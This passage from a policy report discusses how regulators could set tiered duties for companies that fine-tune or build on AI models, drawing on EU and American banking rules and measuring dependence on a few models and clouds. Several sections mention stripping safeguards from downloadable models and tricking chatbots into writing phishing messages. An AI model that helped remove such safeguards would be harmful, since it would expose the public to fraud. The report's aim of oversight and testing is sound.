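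Williams and colleagues propose that a fine-tuner should have duties if it has "intentionally or knowingly" altered a regulated model's safeguards significantly. That wording spares companies that weakened safeguards unknowingly, but it also gives companies a reason not to test their fine-tuned models, because a company that never tests cannot knowingly have weakened them. To address this, they would also cover companies that had other reasons to suspect an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer, a large gain on tasks in high-risk fields or heavy use of computing power. A simpler remedy would be to require a short standard test of every fine-tune that a company sells or offers to the public.

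To apply the test, a regulator would also have to compare a company's product with the developer's original release, rather than with the version the company started from. Suppose somebody removes the safeguards from a downloadable model and publishes the result, and a software company then fine-tunes that version for its own product. The company has removed no safeguards itself, so it could avoid the developer's duties if the regulator compared its product only with the altered version.

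Measuring capability is harder. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, describes two ways to tell how much a modified model differs from the original. A tester can compare the two models' abilities or individual answers directly, or use proxies such as the computing power and data used to modify the model. Direct comparison would find a fine-tune that made a model much better at breaking into networks. But it would also flag a model trained to reply only in Welsh, since nearly every answer would differ. A regulator should therefore look at gains on a short list of dangerous skills and ignore other changes.

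A capability gain can be legitimate. A security company may fine-tune a model to find more vulnerabilities, a skill that a criminal would also value. A gain should therefore lead to a closer look at the company and its security, without presuming wrongdoing. A capability trigger that covered only training would also miss the gains that integrators get by adding tools.

For hosted fine-tuning, the developer should run the tests on every version, because it has the weights, the original results and the staff. The customer would take on duties only if it wanted to use a version that had failed. This rule would spare most of the thousands of companies that fine-tune on routine paperwork, and it does not depend on whether the Commission would treat the customer or the developer as the modifier.

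For downloadable models, the companies that sell or publish a modified version can run the safeguard test themselves, and a regulator can repeat it on its own copy. Nobody can do this for private copies whose owners can't be traced. The main protection against those owners is for the developer to fine-tune the model as an attacker would before publishing the weights, and then decide whether the model is safe to release.

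## Setting the duties for each tier and deciding who checks them

Putting a company in a higher tier matters only if the tier brings duties and somebody checks that the company performs them. Banking has detailed models for both. EU law is the most specific, because it sets out what a bank must do about an important supplier and what their contract must contain.

### What a higher tier requires of a bank and its supplier

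The European Union's DORA distinguishes technology contracts that support a critical or important function from others, but requires some checks for both. Before signing, a bank must confirm that the supplier is suitable, check for conflicts of interest and assess whether the contract would increase its reliance on one company. It may sign only if the supplier meets appropriate security standards.

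Every technology contract must require the supplier to name the places where it will process data, return the data if it goes bankrupt, cooperate with the bank's regulators, and help with incidents free of charge or at a price agreed in advance. Advisera's *Article 30* reproduces the full list, including the clauses the law adds for critical functions. For those functions, the supplier must also accept measurable performance targets, warn the bank of anything that could seriously affect the service, test its own contingency plans and take part in the bank's simulated cyberattacks. The bank, its auditors and its regulator get "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". If the contract ends, the supplier must keep working through a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere.

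The bank continues to oversee the supplier after signing the contract, and decides in advance how often to audit it and what to look at. For critical functions, the bank also writes and tests an exit plan and identifies alternatives. Its contracts must let it leave if the supplier seriously breaks the law or the contract, if the supplier's security proves weak, or if the arrangement stops the regulator from supervising the bank properly.

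### Translating the duties for AI companies

Nearly all of these duties protect the buyer from the seller. A developer worried about misuse is the seller, so its contract would have to require the customer to give it information and rights of inspection. Some of the banking duties are easier to reverse in this way than others.

The rule on subcontracting carries over best to AI. A DORA contract must state whether the supplier may subcontract a critical service, and on what conditions. An AI developer's contract could state whether the customer may pass on its access to the model, and require the customer to apply the same checks to whoever receives that access. This would be the most important clause in a reseller's contract.

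Checks before signing a contract also carry over from banking, but here the company would describe its product, the tools it plans to connect to the model, and the staff who will have logins.

Incident reports need a new trigger, because a bank wants to hear about interruptions, whereas a model developer needs to hear about misuse even when the product is working perfectly. If the supplier of the bank's chat assistant found that someone had used it to write phishing messages and told the developer, the developer could search its other customers' traffic for the same misuse. The supplier should also report to a regulator, because both it and the developer would have commercial reasons to keep the matter quiet.

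Audit rights are harder to transfer from banking. A bank rarely wants to enter its supplier's business, but AI developers also sell finished applications, so an integrator that gave a developer unrestricted access would be showing its designs to a possible rival. DORA has two softer arrangements that could help. If an audit would affect other clients' rights, the bank and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance, and a very small financial firm can leave the audit to an independent party that the supplier appoints. An independent auditor makes sense for AI companies too, but the regulator should choose the auditor, since the company under audit has an incentive to pick a lenient one.

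The equivalent of DORA's simulated attacks would be attempts to misuse the AI product. DORA lets several banks test a shared supplier together, and regulators in different countries can accept the results. Twenty software companies using the same model for similar helplines could likewise share the cost of a test. Each would still have to test its own instructions and tools, where many of the weaknesses would be.

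The transition period makes sense for dependence risk but is dangerous for misuse risk. The thousand clinics that rely on a message-sorter need months of notice before a developer withdraws the model. But requiring a developer to keep serving a customer it has discovered selling attack code would prolong the harm. The contract should therefore provide a transition period unless the service is ending because of serious misuse. If a legitimate product shares an account with one used for misuse, the developer could keep the legitimate product running on a more restricted model.

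A tested plan for cutting off access would be a useful substitute for an exit plan, which does little to prevent misuse because nobody outside the company benefits from its ability to change supplier. An integrator whose assistant can order bank cards should be able to show that it can block one user, or switch off the card tool, within minutes at any hour. Uptime targets and lists of data locations also do not prevent misuse, though they remain useful for reliability and privacy.

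These duties can be matched to the conditions that put a company in a higher tier.

| What puts the company there | Duties |
|---|---|
| Any paid access | Follow the developer's usage policy, apply it to the company's own customers, report serious misuse |
| Restrictions on dangerous capabilities lifted | Verified and named users, strong login security, no resale, stored logs, outside audits, immediate cut-off for misuse |
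| Tools that change other people's systems without approval | Hired attackers to test the product, limits on each tool, a rehearsed plan for stopping |
| Many people depend on the product | A tested backup, notice of changes, a transition period |

A company that met two conditions would have both sets of duties. Most companies would stay in the first row, where the duties are a small burden for anyone not already misusing the model.

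### Duties the EU has set for integrators and deployers

The AI Act has its own tiers, but it sorts systems by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk, from banned practices to minimal risk. The high-risk level includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. An integrator that builds a CV-sorter on another company's model is the provider of a high-risk system and has the heaviest duties.

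A company can also become a provider without building anything new. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists rebranding a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, and changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A recruitment agency would do the last of these if it used a general writing assistant to rank applicants, even if it never trained the model. By contrast, a company that fine-tunes a model takes on a model developer's duties only if it crosses the one-third computing threshold or otherwise changes the model significantly.

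The new provider needs information that only the original one has. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. An original provider can therefore avoid the duty by adding such a statement to its terms of use, and many probably will.

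A separate clause gives integrators more protection. A company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and other help it will give. The supplier of a general-purpose model can't avoid this by releasing it free under an open-source licence. The clause is the closest the Act comes to DORA's contract rules, and breaches of it now carry fines. Unlike DORA, it has no minimum list of terms, so a small integrator negotiating with a developer that may offer everyone the same contract can't point to a list in the law, as a bank can.

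Companies that use high-risk systems have lighter duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report risks and incidents. They must also put competent people in charge of human oversight. Under the article's text, which activeMind.legal reproduces, those people must have the necessary "training and authority".

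Real oversight is difficult to prove. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, asks companies for a named reviewer, a trigger for stepping in, a route for passing problems upward, and a record of what happened when the system misbehaved. It dismisses the organisational chart that companies tend to produce instead. The evidence it asks for would also expose an employee who just presses an approval button 500 times a day. If that employee refused nothing in a year, either the system was nearly perfect or the employee wasn't reviewing.

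None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The July amendment moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A CV-sorter launched in November 2027 could in theory stay exempt for years. Integrators may replace the underlying model every few months, so it matters to them whether that would count as a significant design change.

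Some lighter rules already apply. Since August 2026, deployers have had to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the amendment softened this duty by adding that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

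A European Union rule that took effect on 2 December 2026 bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to produce it without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. The European Union gives refusal training, filters and abuse detection as examples of safeguards.

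The ban covers every provider of such a system, whatever its size or sector. Lawmakers could use the same wording for other kinds of misuse. If it covered fraud, the supplier of the bank's assistant would be responsible once strangers could reliably get phishing messages from the chat window and the supplier had no reasonable defence against this. A test of what a product foreseeably does suits small companies better than a test of market share. The word "reasonable" allows a stricter standard for a company with access to attack code than for the maker of a recipe app, but it also leaves room for argument about what a small company could afford.

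Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who is responsible when a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model but doesn't change it enough to create a new one. The developer's documentation then no longer matches the model the company is using, and perhaps nobody has to update the documentation.

### American law and the April 2026 model-risk guidance

American rules for frontier AI mostly apply only to developers. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, so it covers almost no downstream companies. Banks might seem to be an exception, because regulators have long told them how to manage the models they use.

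Bankers use "model risk" to mean the danger of relying on a wrong or badly used model. The April 2026 guidance covers how banks should develop, validate, monitor and govern their models, including products they buy from vendors. It excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions with some independence, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, 2026). The agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of both.

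A bank that buys a conventional credit-scoring model has guidance on validating it, but that guidance does not cover the bank's chat assistant. A regulator that waits for a technology to settle may wait a long time. A tiering scheme for AI could make the same mistake if it defines its tiers around today's kinds of product.

The guidance is also weak where it does apply. It sets no enforceable standards, and ignoring it will not by itself lead examiners to criticise a bank. But it treats size sensibly. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it also covers smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk. An AI scheme could likewise exempt small companies in general but still cover those with dangerous access.

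Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have some tools for making sure AI systems operate safely. That is plausible for mistakes that hurt the bank, since an examiner can ask how a bank knows that its assistant quotes the right fees. Those tools help much less with misuse that harms people outside the bank.

### Tiers that developers already operate

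Developers have filled some of the gap through their contracts. Their usage policies bind every API customer, and some set stricter requirements for sensitive products. Anthropic's September 2025 policy, for example, required companies that offered the public advice in fields such as law and finance to have a qualified professional review the advice and to disclose the use of AI. This creates a tier based on sensitivity of use, and each company decides for itself whether it belongs in that tier.

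Developers decide who gets access to dangerous capabilities. In February 2026, OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity to get help with legitimate security work that the model might otherwise refuse. Companies could request access for a whole team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only group. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, about 50 at first, that could use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software.

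Biology has a similar arrangement. Since May 2025, Anthropic has run automatic filters on its most capable models to block help with biological and other weapons, and it can exempt vetted customers whose legitimate research would trigger them. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need to ask questions that would look alarming from an anonymous account.

These programmes show that a tier based on capability is practical. A developer can set one up in weeks, change it when a new model appears and withdraw access in seconds. But the developer also decides who counts as trustworthy, so a start-up whose security product competes with the developer's own has to ask a rival for permission. Developers can also reach different decisions about the same applicant, so a company that one refuses may try another. Large, well-known organisations are easier to vet, which may leave a small hospital's IT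 team with weaker tools than the attackers it faces.

### Four possible overseers

Developers could remain the only ones who check their customers. Governments could instead give the job to each sector's regulators, a new AI regulator, or a body that certifies companies.

| Overseer | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Legal power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model, but often not the customer's field | Earns money from the companies it checks and competes with some of them | Can end access at once; has only the inspection rights in its contract | Low for the public; customers pay through prices |
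| Sector regulator | Knows the field; few AI specialists | Little, apart from closeness to the industry | Strong over licensed firms, weaker over their suppliers | Moderate, since it already has staff and visits firms |
| New AI regulator | Can specialise once it has hired people | Little, apart from pressure to promote the AI industry | Can cover every sector if the law allows | High at the start |
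| Certifying body | Depends on its assessors | Income may come from the companies it certifies | Can only withdraw a certificate | Many buyers can share one assessment |

The developer can catch misuse faster than a regulator can, and speed matters a lot when, for example, a recipe app starts scanning networks overnight. But the developer would lose the most revenue by cutting off its largest customers, whose misuse could do the most damage. Its power also ends with its contract, so it cannot act against a company that has moved to a downloadable model.

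Sector regulators have much more authority over the firms they license than over those firms' suppliers. This is true even under DORA's regime for critical suppliers. The EU authority in charge, the Lead Overseer, can demand documents and inspect premises. If a supplier refuses, the overseer can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. But its security recommendations aren't binding. The supplier has 60 days to accept them or explain why it won't, and the overseer can publicise an inadequate answer.

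National regulators' stronger power is to order banks, as a last resort, to suspend or end their use of the supplier's service. An AI regulator that cannot fine a foreign company could similarly tell domestic businesses to stop using its product. This would work well against an integrator with many business customers but badly against a three-person company that sells to criminals. Inspections abroad are also easy to block, because the European Union allows them only if the supplier consents and the other country's authorities do not object.

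Having the legal power to examine companies also doesn't guarantee that a regulator will do it well. The FDIC can examine many of the suppliers that banks use, but ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC needs to improve third-party service provider exam program* (2025) reported criticism of how it does so. A health regulator that had never examined a software company would start with less experience than the FDIC. The three-person company that tests other businesses' defences may not have a sector regulator.

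A new regulator could cover that company. The EU's AI Office is an example of a regulator with strong powers but a narrow remit. Since the July amendment, it alone has overseen most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises, demand access to a system, appoint outside experts and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

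Most integrators build on somebody else's model, so national authorities oversee them instead. For a bank's own high-risk systems, that is normally the financial supervisor. A national authority that suspects a company the AI Office oversees can refer the case, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. That delay may be acceptable for a flawed CV-sorter, but it is very long for stolen access to attack code. The division also means that the specialists who know the models are in Brussels, while dozens of national offices oversee the companies that build on them.

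### A certifying body on the American banking plan

The fourth option comes from a plan that the FDIC discussed with the industry in the summer of 2026. Small and large banks often send the same supplier the same long questionnaire. The draft term sheet, *Banking Innovation Standards Development Organization* (2026), proposes a public-private body that would write common standards. Independent assessors would test suppliers against them, and a linked programme would issue certificates and keep a register. *Planned FDIC standards for tech vendors may help small banks* (Lucy, 2026) reported in August that talks with trade groups were at an early stage. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that the FDIC had earlier asked for views on voluntary certification of both models and suppliers. The new draft would also let the body certify a model.

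The scheme would be voluntary for banks and suppliers, and companies missing from the register would not be blacklisted. A voluntary scheme suits dependence risk, because a good supplier gains customers by showing its certificate. It does little about misuse, because a company planning to resell its access wouldn't apply.

The draft denies that a certificate would be a "safe harbor", the American legal term for protection from enforcement, but in effect it would be one for a bank's decision to take on a certified supplier. The agencies would take no action against the bank over that decision, and the bank would be liable only for how it managed the supplier afterwards. If regulators gave developers the same promise, a developer that unlocked attack code for a certified company would have little reason to investigate further, even if something about the company seemed odd.

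Certificates also go out of date. A fine-tuner can change a model's behaviour in an afternoon, long before an annual renewal. The draft allows continuous monitoring and lets the agencies suspend a certificate in an emergency, but only in rare circumstances such as substantial harm to consumers. A certifier would do better to assess things that change slowly, such as login security and staff vetting, and leave the model's behaviour to tests of each version.

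It is not yet clear how independent the assessors would be. The body would set rules on conflicts of interest, but its board, its funding and its sanctions for poor assessors have not been decided. Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026) lists bankers' and fintech associations among the groups working on the plan. Their members would buy and sell the certified services, so they know the subject but also have an interest in a standard that is easy to meet.

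No single overseer can handle every part of overseeing downstream AI companies well. A developer should make the first decision on dangerous capabilities and cut off misuse, because nobody else can act as fast. A regulator should be able to examine those decisions, penalize both the developer and the customer, and hear appeals from companies that a developer has refused. Sector regulators are the natural choice for products in their field that many people depend on, and certifiers could supply routine evidence to all the overseers. The main risk of dividing the work this way is that each overseer assumes another has checked, so the law should assign each condition in the tiers to one overseer.

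### Who pays for the checking

Britain is working out how to charge for its new oversight of critical third parties. On 24 November 2026 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA asked for views by 19 January 2027 on the principles of charging, the income on which to base fees, the fee model and how to calculate the fees. Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026) reports that they also want suppliers that think they are likely to be designated to provide data on their income. When the regulators wrote the regime's main rules, suppliers wanted to limit their costs, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information.

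The EU already makes critical suppliers pay the full cost of their oversight, in proportion to their turnover. But the AI Office can recover its costs only when a company has broken the rules, so the public pays for inspections that find nothing wrong.

Turnover is a sensible basis for charging cloud companies because the largest suppliers need the most oversight, but it works poorly when the concern is misuse. If a regulator spends £6 million a year examining 200 companies with access to dangerous capabilities, the average examination costs £30,000. If those companies have a combined turnover of £20 billion, a fee proportional to turnover would be 0.03%. A small security company with £400,000 in sales would then pay £120, and its larger competitors would pay for nearly all of its examination. A flat fee of £30,000 would take 7.5% of its sales and might drive it out of the market.

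The regulator could instead charge developers for each account they unlock. The company that creates the risk would then bear the cost and have a reason to unlock fewer accounts. But if a customer spends only £10,000 a year on the model, no sensible developer will pay £30,000 to serve it, and the small hospital's IT team would be refused again, this time because of the charge. Charging developers in proportion to their revenue from all customers avoids this, since one more small customer would add almost nothing to the bill. But it also removes the incentive to be selective, so the regulator would have to penalise careless vetting instead.

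## Accounting for dependence on a few models and clouds

A company that keeps a tested backup, as its tier requires, can still lose service if the backup fails at the same time as the main system. This could easily happen with AI, because thousands of products run on a handful of models and those models run on a handful of clouds. Banking supervisors use the term "concentration risk" for the risk that grows when many companies rely on the same few suppliers.

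### How many products can fail together

The most familiar cause is an outage. On 20 October 2025, two automated processes in Amazon's northern Virginia cloud region conflicted and deleted the internet address of a database service, so other software could no longer find it. Many of Amazon's own services that used the database also failed. Amazon restored the address in about three hours, but the resulting failures lasted most of the day. The AI search service Perplexity went down, and customers of Lloyds Bank and Halifax in Britain had trouble reaching their accounts because the banks depended on computers in Virginia.

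A flaw in a model can spread just as widely and is harder to notice. Suppose an update to Tern, the invented model from the fine-tuning example, makes it read "tightness in the chest" as a sign of anxiety. Every message-sorter built on Tern starts marking some urgent messages as routine. Each clinic sees perhaps one such mistake a month and blames bad luck. A clinic that changes supplier will still have the problem if the new supplier also uses Tern. Misuse can spread the same way, because a trick that gets one company's chatbot to write phishing messages will often work on other products that use the same model.

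Switching to another developer's model may not fully solve the problem of dependence. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the mistakes of many models. On one widely used test, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when the models came from different companies.

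A supplier can also withdraw access to its models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude 3 models it had given Windsurf, a coding software company, with less than five days' notice, according to Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan. At the time OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was reported to be buying Windsurf, and an Anthropic founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf kept going partly because other companies also hosted Claude and because users could connect their own Anthropic accounts. A small integrator whose only contract was with the developer would have found it much harder to keep its service running.

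### What British financial firms report

The most detailed recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) gives more of the results on outside suppliers. The 2024 cloud figure comes from the law firm CMS's *BoE/FCA*.

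| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems that come from third parties | 33% | 39% |
| Highly material AI systems that come from third parties | 35% | 53% |
| AI systems that firms rate as highly material | 16% | 7% |
| Cloud and computing relationships held by the three largest providers | 73% | 79% |

The share of highly material systems that come from outside rose from 35% to 53%, but few systems are highly material. If 7% of systems are highly material and 53% of those come from outside, fewer than one reported system in 25 is both, down from more than one in 20 in 2024. The number of highly material systems rose, so the number bought from outside must have risen by at least half. Some of that increase may reflect a bigger survey, since the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covered only 118 firms. Ten firms reported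 43% of all systems in 2026, so a few large banks could also have moved the percentages a lot. The regulators cautioned against comparing the surveys directly.

Only 24% of survey respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Most (81%) said they relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. More than half said that applying model-risk principles to suppliers' models was a governance difficulty. These firms would struggle to tell whether two of their suppliers shared a flaw.

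Respondents expect the problem to grow. Critical third-party dependencies are a high or severe concern for 40% now, and 63% expect them to be one in one to three years. Even more respondents are concerned about cyberattacks. DIGIT reports that 57% see a high or severe risk of criminals exploiting AI-related threats at scale, and 80% expect that level of risk within three years.

For now, an outage at a model developer would mostly slow down staff. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, but most used them to support human decisions, and only 16% used them for automated communications with customers. No more than 9% expected to let agents start payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes within a year. These answers are consistent with the Bank of England's view in April that AI had not yet created a systemic risk. But 34% expected agents to be writing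 to customers by late 2027, so an assistant that handles four in five of a bank's customer contacts may soon be common.

### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. Squaring gives large suppliers more weight. The index is close to zero in a market of many tiny suppliers and reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market.

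Suppose all the AI products in a country run on four models. Tern has 40% of the market, Heron 30%, Plover 20% and Wren 10%. Tern and Plover run on the same cloud, while Heron and Wren each have a cloud of their own.

| Layer | Shares | Sum of squares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 | 3,000 |
| Clouds | 60, 30, 10 | 3,600 + 900 + 100 | 4,600 |

The index divided by 10,000 is the chance that two products picked at random share a supplier. Here the chance is 30% for models and 46% for clouds. A regulator that looked only at models would therefore underestimate how many products an outage could stop at once. The model index is the better measure of exposure to a shared flaw, because a flaw in Tern is present whichever cloud runs it.

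Concentration makes downtime vary more from day to day, but does not by itself increase the average. Suppose each cloud has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, independently of the others. An average of 1% of products will be down however the market is divided. For clouds that fail independently with the same probability p, the variance (a measure of spread) of the share of products that are down is p × (1 − p) × index ÷ 10,000. An index of 4,600 instead of 3,000 therefore raises the variance by 53%. With many small clouds, a few products are down at any time and their customers can go elsewhere. With one cloud, all products fail together on an average of one day in 100.

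By the same formula, a high index is not always bad. If moving onto fewer clouds cut the chance of failure from 1% to 0.6%, because the larger companies employed better engineers, average downtime would fall and the variance would be slightly lower at an index of 4,600 than it was at 3,000. A regulator that broke up the market without checking reliability could make both worse.

In the British survey, three clouds hold 79% of reported relationships, which puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index between roughly 2,080, if their shares are equal, and 6,240, if one company holds nearly all of the 79%. American merger guidelines issued in 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, although that threshold is meant to identify market power and is of little use for judging the risk of outages. The survey also counts every relationship equally, whether it supports a trial project or a payment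 system. A regulator worried about resilience should calculate shares from the services that people cannot do without.

Figures for models are harder to use. CMS reports that the three largest model providers had 44% of reported relationships in the 2024 survey, well below the share for clouds. But foundation models, the general-purpose models that include frontier models, then made up only 17% of AI uses, while generative AI accounts for 56% of reported systems in 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found OpenAI's models in use at 76% of industry respondents, Google's at 57%, Anthropic's at 35% and DeepSeek's at 15%. These percentages add up to 183% because many firms use several developers' models, so they can't be squared and summed to give a concentration index. They suggest that many firms already have a contract with a second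 developer. But a second contract does not by itself provide a backup, since a firm may use one model for writing code and another for summarising documents without having prepared either to replace the other.

The same report found that 48% of the regulators it surveyed used OpenAI's models. If a regulator uses a model to look for signs of fraud in banks' reports, and the banks use the same model to screen payments, both could miss the same fraud.

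### What happened with American core providers

American community banks are an example of entrenched dependence on a few suppliers. The OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks’ Engagement with Core Service Providers* cites research published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City on core providers, the companies that run banks' basic software. In 2022 the three largest served more than 70% of deposit-taking institutions, and the largest alone served 42%. If each institution had one core provider, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of market shares, was at least 2,150, because 42 squared is 1,764 and the other two providers add at least 392.

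Banks told the OCC that some of these providers keep customers by limiting which outside products a bank can connect, charging for access to the bank's own data, or supplying that data in formats that modern systems cannot easily read. They said providers also bundle in unwanted services, lengthen contracts, and use non-disclosure agreements that stop banks from comparing prices. In a trade association's poll, banks rated their providers' effectiveness at 2.78 out of 5. New companies have tried to enter the market, but the OCC says switching costs prevent many community banks from benefiting.

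Companies that use AI can still switch providers more easily than these banks can. Several clouds sell the same model, and an integrator can often connect a rival model in a few days. But switching gets harder as a product develops. An integrator adjusts its instructions and tests to the quirks of one model. If it fine-tunes the model on the developer's computers, it usually cannot take the fine-tuned version elsewhere, because the developer keeps the weights. It may also build the product around tools that only one cloud offers. A regulator that wants to prevent a market like the one for core banking should act while switching is still easy.

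### Why most of the duties belong with developers and clouds

A single customer can do almost nothing to reduce concentration. If an integrator with 0.1% of the market moved from Tern to Wren, the model index would fall from 3,000 to 2,994. But if Tern's developer moved half of Tern's traffic to a fourth cloud, the clouds' shares would become 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the hosting index would fall from 4,600 to 3,000. Hundreds of integrators would have to change supplier to have the same effect.

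A customer also has too little reason to help reduce concentration. It bears the full cost of moving to a less popular model, which may be worse, while most of the benefit of a less concentrated market goes to others. This is why the argument for regulating concentration is strongest for suppliers at the top of the chain, and why Britain and the EU designate cloud providers for direct oversight.

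Comparable duties on a developer would address the three ways products fail together. For outages, the developer could run each widely used model on at least two clouds and practise moving traffic between them. For flaws, it could send an update to a small share of traffic first, keep the old version available for several months, and warn every customer when one of them finds a serious fault. For withdrawal, the transition period described earlier would apply, so Windsurf would have had more than five days, even if Anthropic had good commercial reasons to stop supplying it.

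These duties cost a developer much less per product than the same precautions would cost its customers. A developer with 10,000 customers that spent £5 million a year on a second cloud would spend £500 a year on each, and no small software company could arrange a comparable backup for that amount.

Supervisors still rely heavily on pressing the banks that use AI models. Citing unnamed sources, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators are asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. It also reports that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. This pressure is reasonable because each bank needs a recovery plan, but no bank's plan can make the developer's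 servers more reliable. American agencies seem to have accepted this in their September statement on core providers.

### Finding single points of failure

It does make sense to require customers of every size to know what they depend on. In September 2026 New York's financial regulator asked firms to identify where several critical functions rely on one provider. Pape (2026) notes in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* that the regulator's earlier guidance on suppliers did not ask for this. The regulator has also told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new AI model can be a reason to update their cyber risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*.

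Suppose a bank buys its chat assistant from one company, its fraud screening from Harrow and its software for checking loan documents from a third company. If all three suppliers use Tern, one bad update could affect the customer helpline, payments and lending on the same morning. The bank might miss this risk because its supplier list shows three separate companies.

A bank can find out which models and clouds its suppliers depend on only if the suppliers tell it. *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) reports a survey in which only 58% of community and midsize banks had the right to audit their IT provider. Many banks could not say what software that provider ran.

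A regulator could solve much of this with a short rule requiring integrators to tell their business customers which model and cloud their product depends on, and to update them when either changes. A three-person company could comply with a single paragraph in its contract. Some integrators would object that the name of the model is a trade secret, but a customer planning for an outage needs it more than a competitor does. Regulators could also collect this information from the customers they already supervise and use it to calculate the index for a whole sector.

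New York's request leaves a gap, because a supplier that is moderately important to 300 firms may not be a single point of failure for any of them. Pooled records such as the EU's registers can fill that gap.

### When customers should carry heavier duties

Some customers are themselves points of concentration, such as the company that sorts patient messages for a thousand clinics and Harrow, with its 481 banks. Better behaviour by Tern's developer would not protect the clinics if the message-sorting company's own software failed. The tested backup that these companies' tier requires should use a different model on a different cloud. In the worked example, a backup that runs Plover would be of little use to a company on Tern because both models share a cloud.

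Good backup plans can still fail if everyone uses them at once. If Tern stopped and all its customers switched to the other three models, those models would have to handle two-thirds more traffic. If the cloud that runs Tern and Plover stopped, Heron and Wren would have to handle two and a half times their normal traffic, and would probably slow down or turn requests away. So besides counting the companies that have a backup, a regulator has to ask the remaining suppliers how much extra traffic they could handle, and perhaps agree in advance that hospitals and payment systems would be served first.

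Heavier duties on integrators could also push customers towards the largest ones. Suppose one company supplies message-sorting software to 28% of clinics and nine smaller companies supply 8% each, for a concentration index of 1,360. A new duty to maintain a backup costs every company £60,000 a year, which is about 2% of the largest company's £2.8 million in sales but 7.5% of each small company's £800,000. If five small companies left the market and their clients spread evenly among the remaining five suppliers, the index would rise to 2,320. If all those clients went to the market leader, it would reach 4,880. Each remaining company would be more reliable, but in that case a single failure at the leader could affect 68% of clinics.

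The evidence for this effect in banking is suggestive at best. The OCC takes the possibility seriously enough to ask whether its own guidance worsens community banks' problems with their suppliers, but its question is not a finding. The complaints it collected were mostly about fees, contracts and incompatible software, which would keep banks with large providers even without the guidance. Bankers also have an interest in blaming regulation.

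Supporters of heavier duties reply that exit plans and spare suppliers make the market less concentrated. This is true of duties that make leaving easier. If a message-sorting company must hand over a clinic's data in a common format and may not charge a large exit fee, the clinic can more easily try a smaller rival. Such a rule puts the most pressure on the largest companies, since they have the most customers to lose. A duty to keep a second system running weighs most on small companies, because it costs nearly the same whatever the company's size.

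A regulator could therefore require every integrator to provide for easy exit, and require a running backup only from those with many dependent users. In this example, it might set the threshold at 20% of clinics, so that only the leader needed a backup. A small company would then have a reason to stay below 20%, but this is less worrying here than it would be for misuse, because a market in which no company exceeded 20% would be fairly safe from a single failure.

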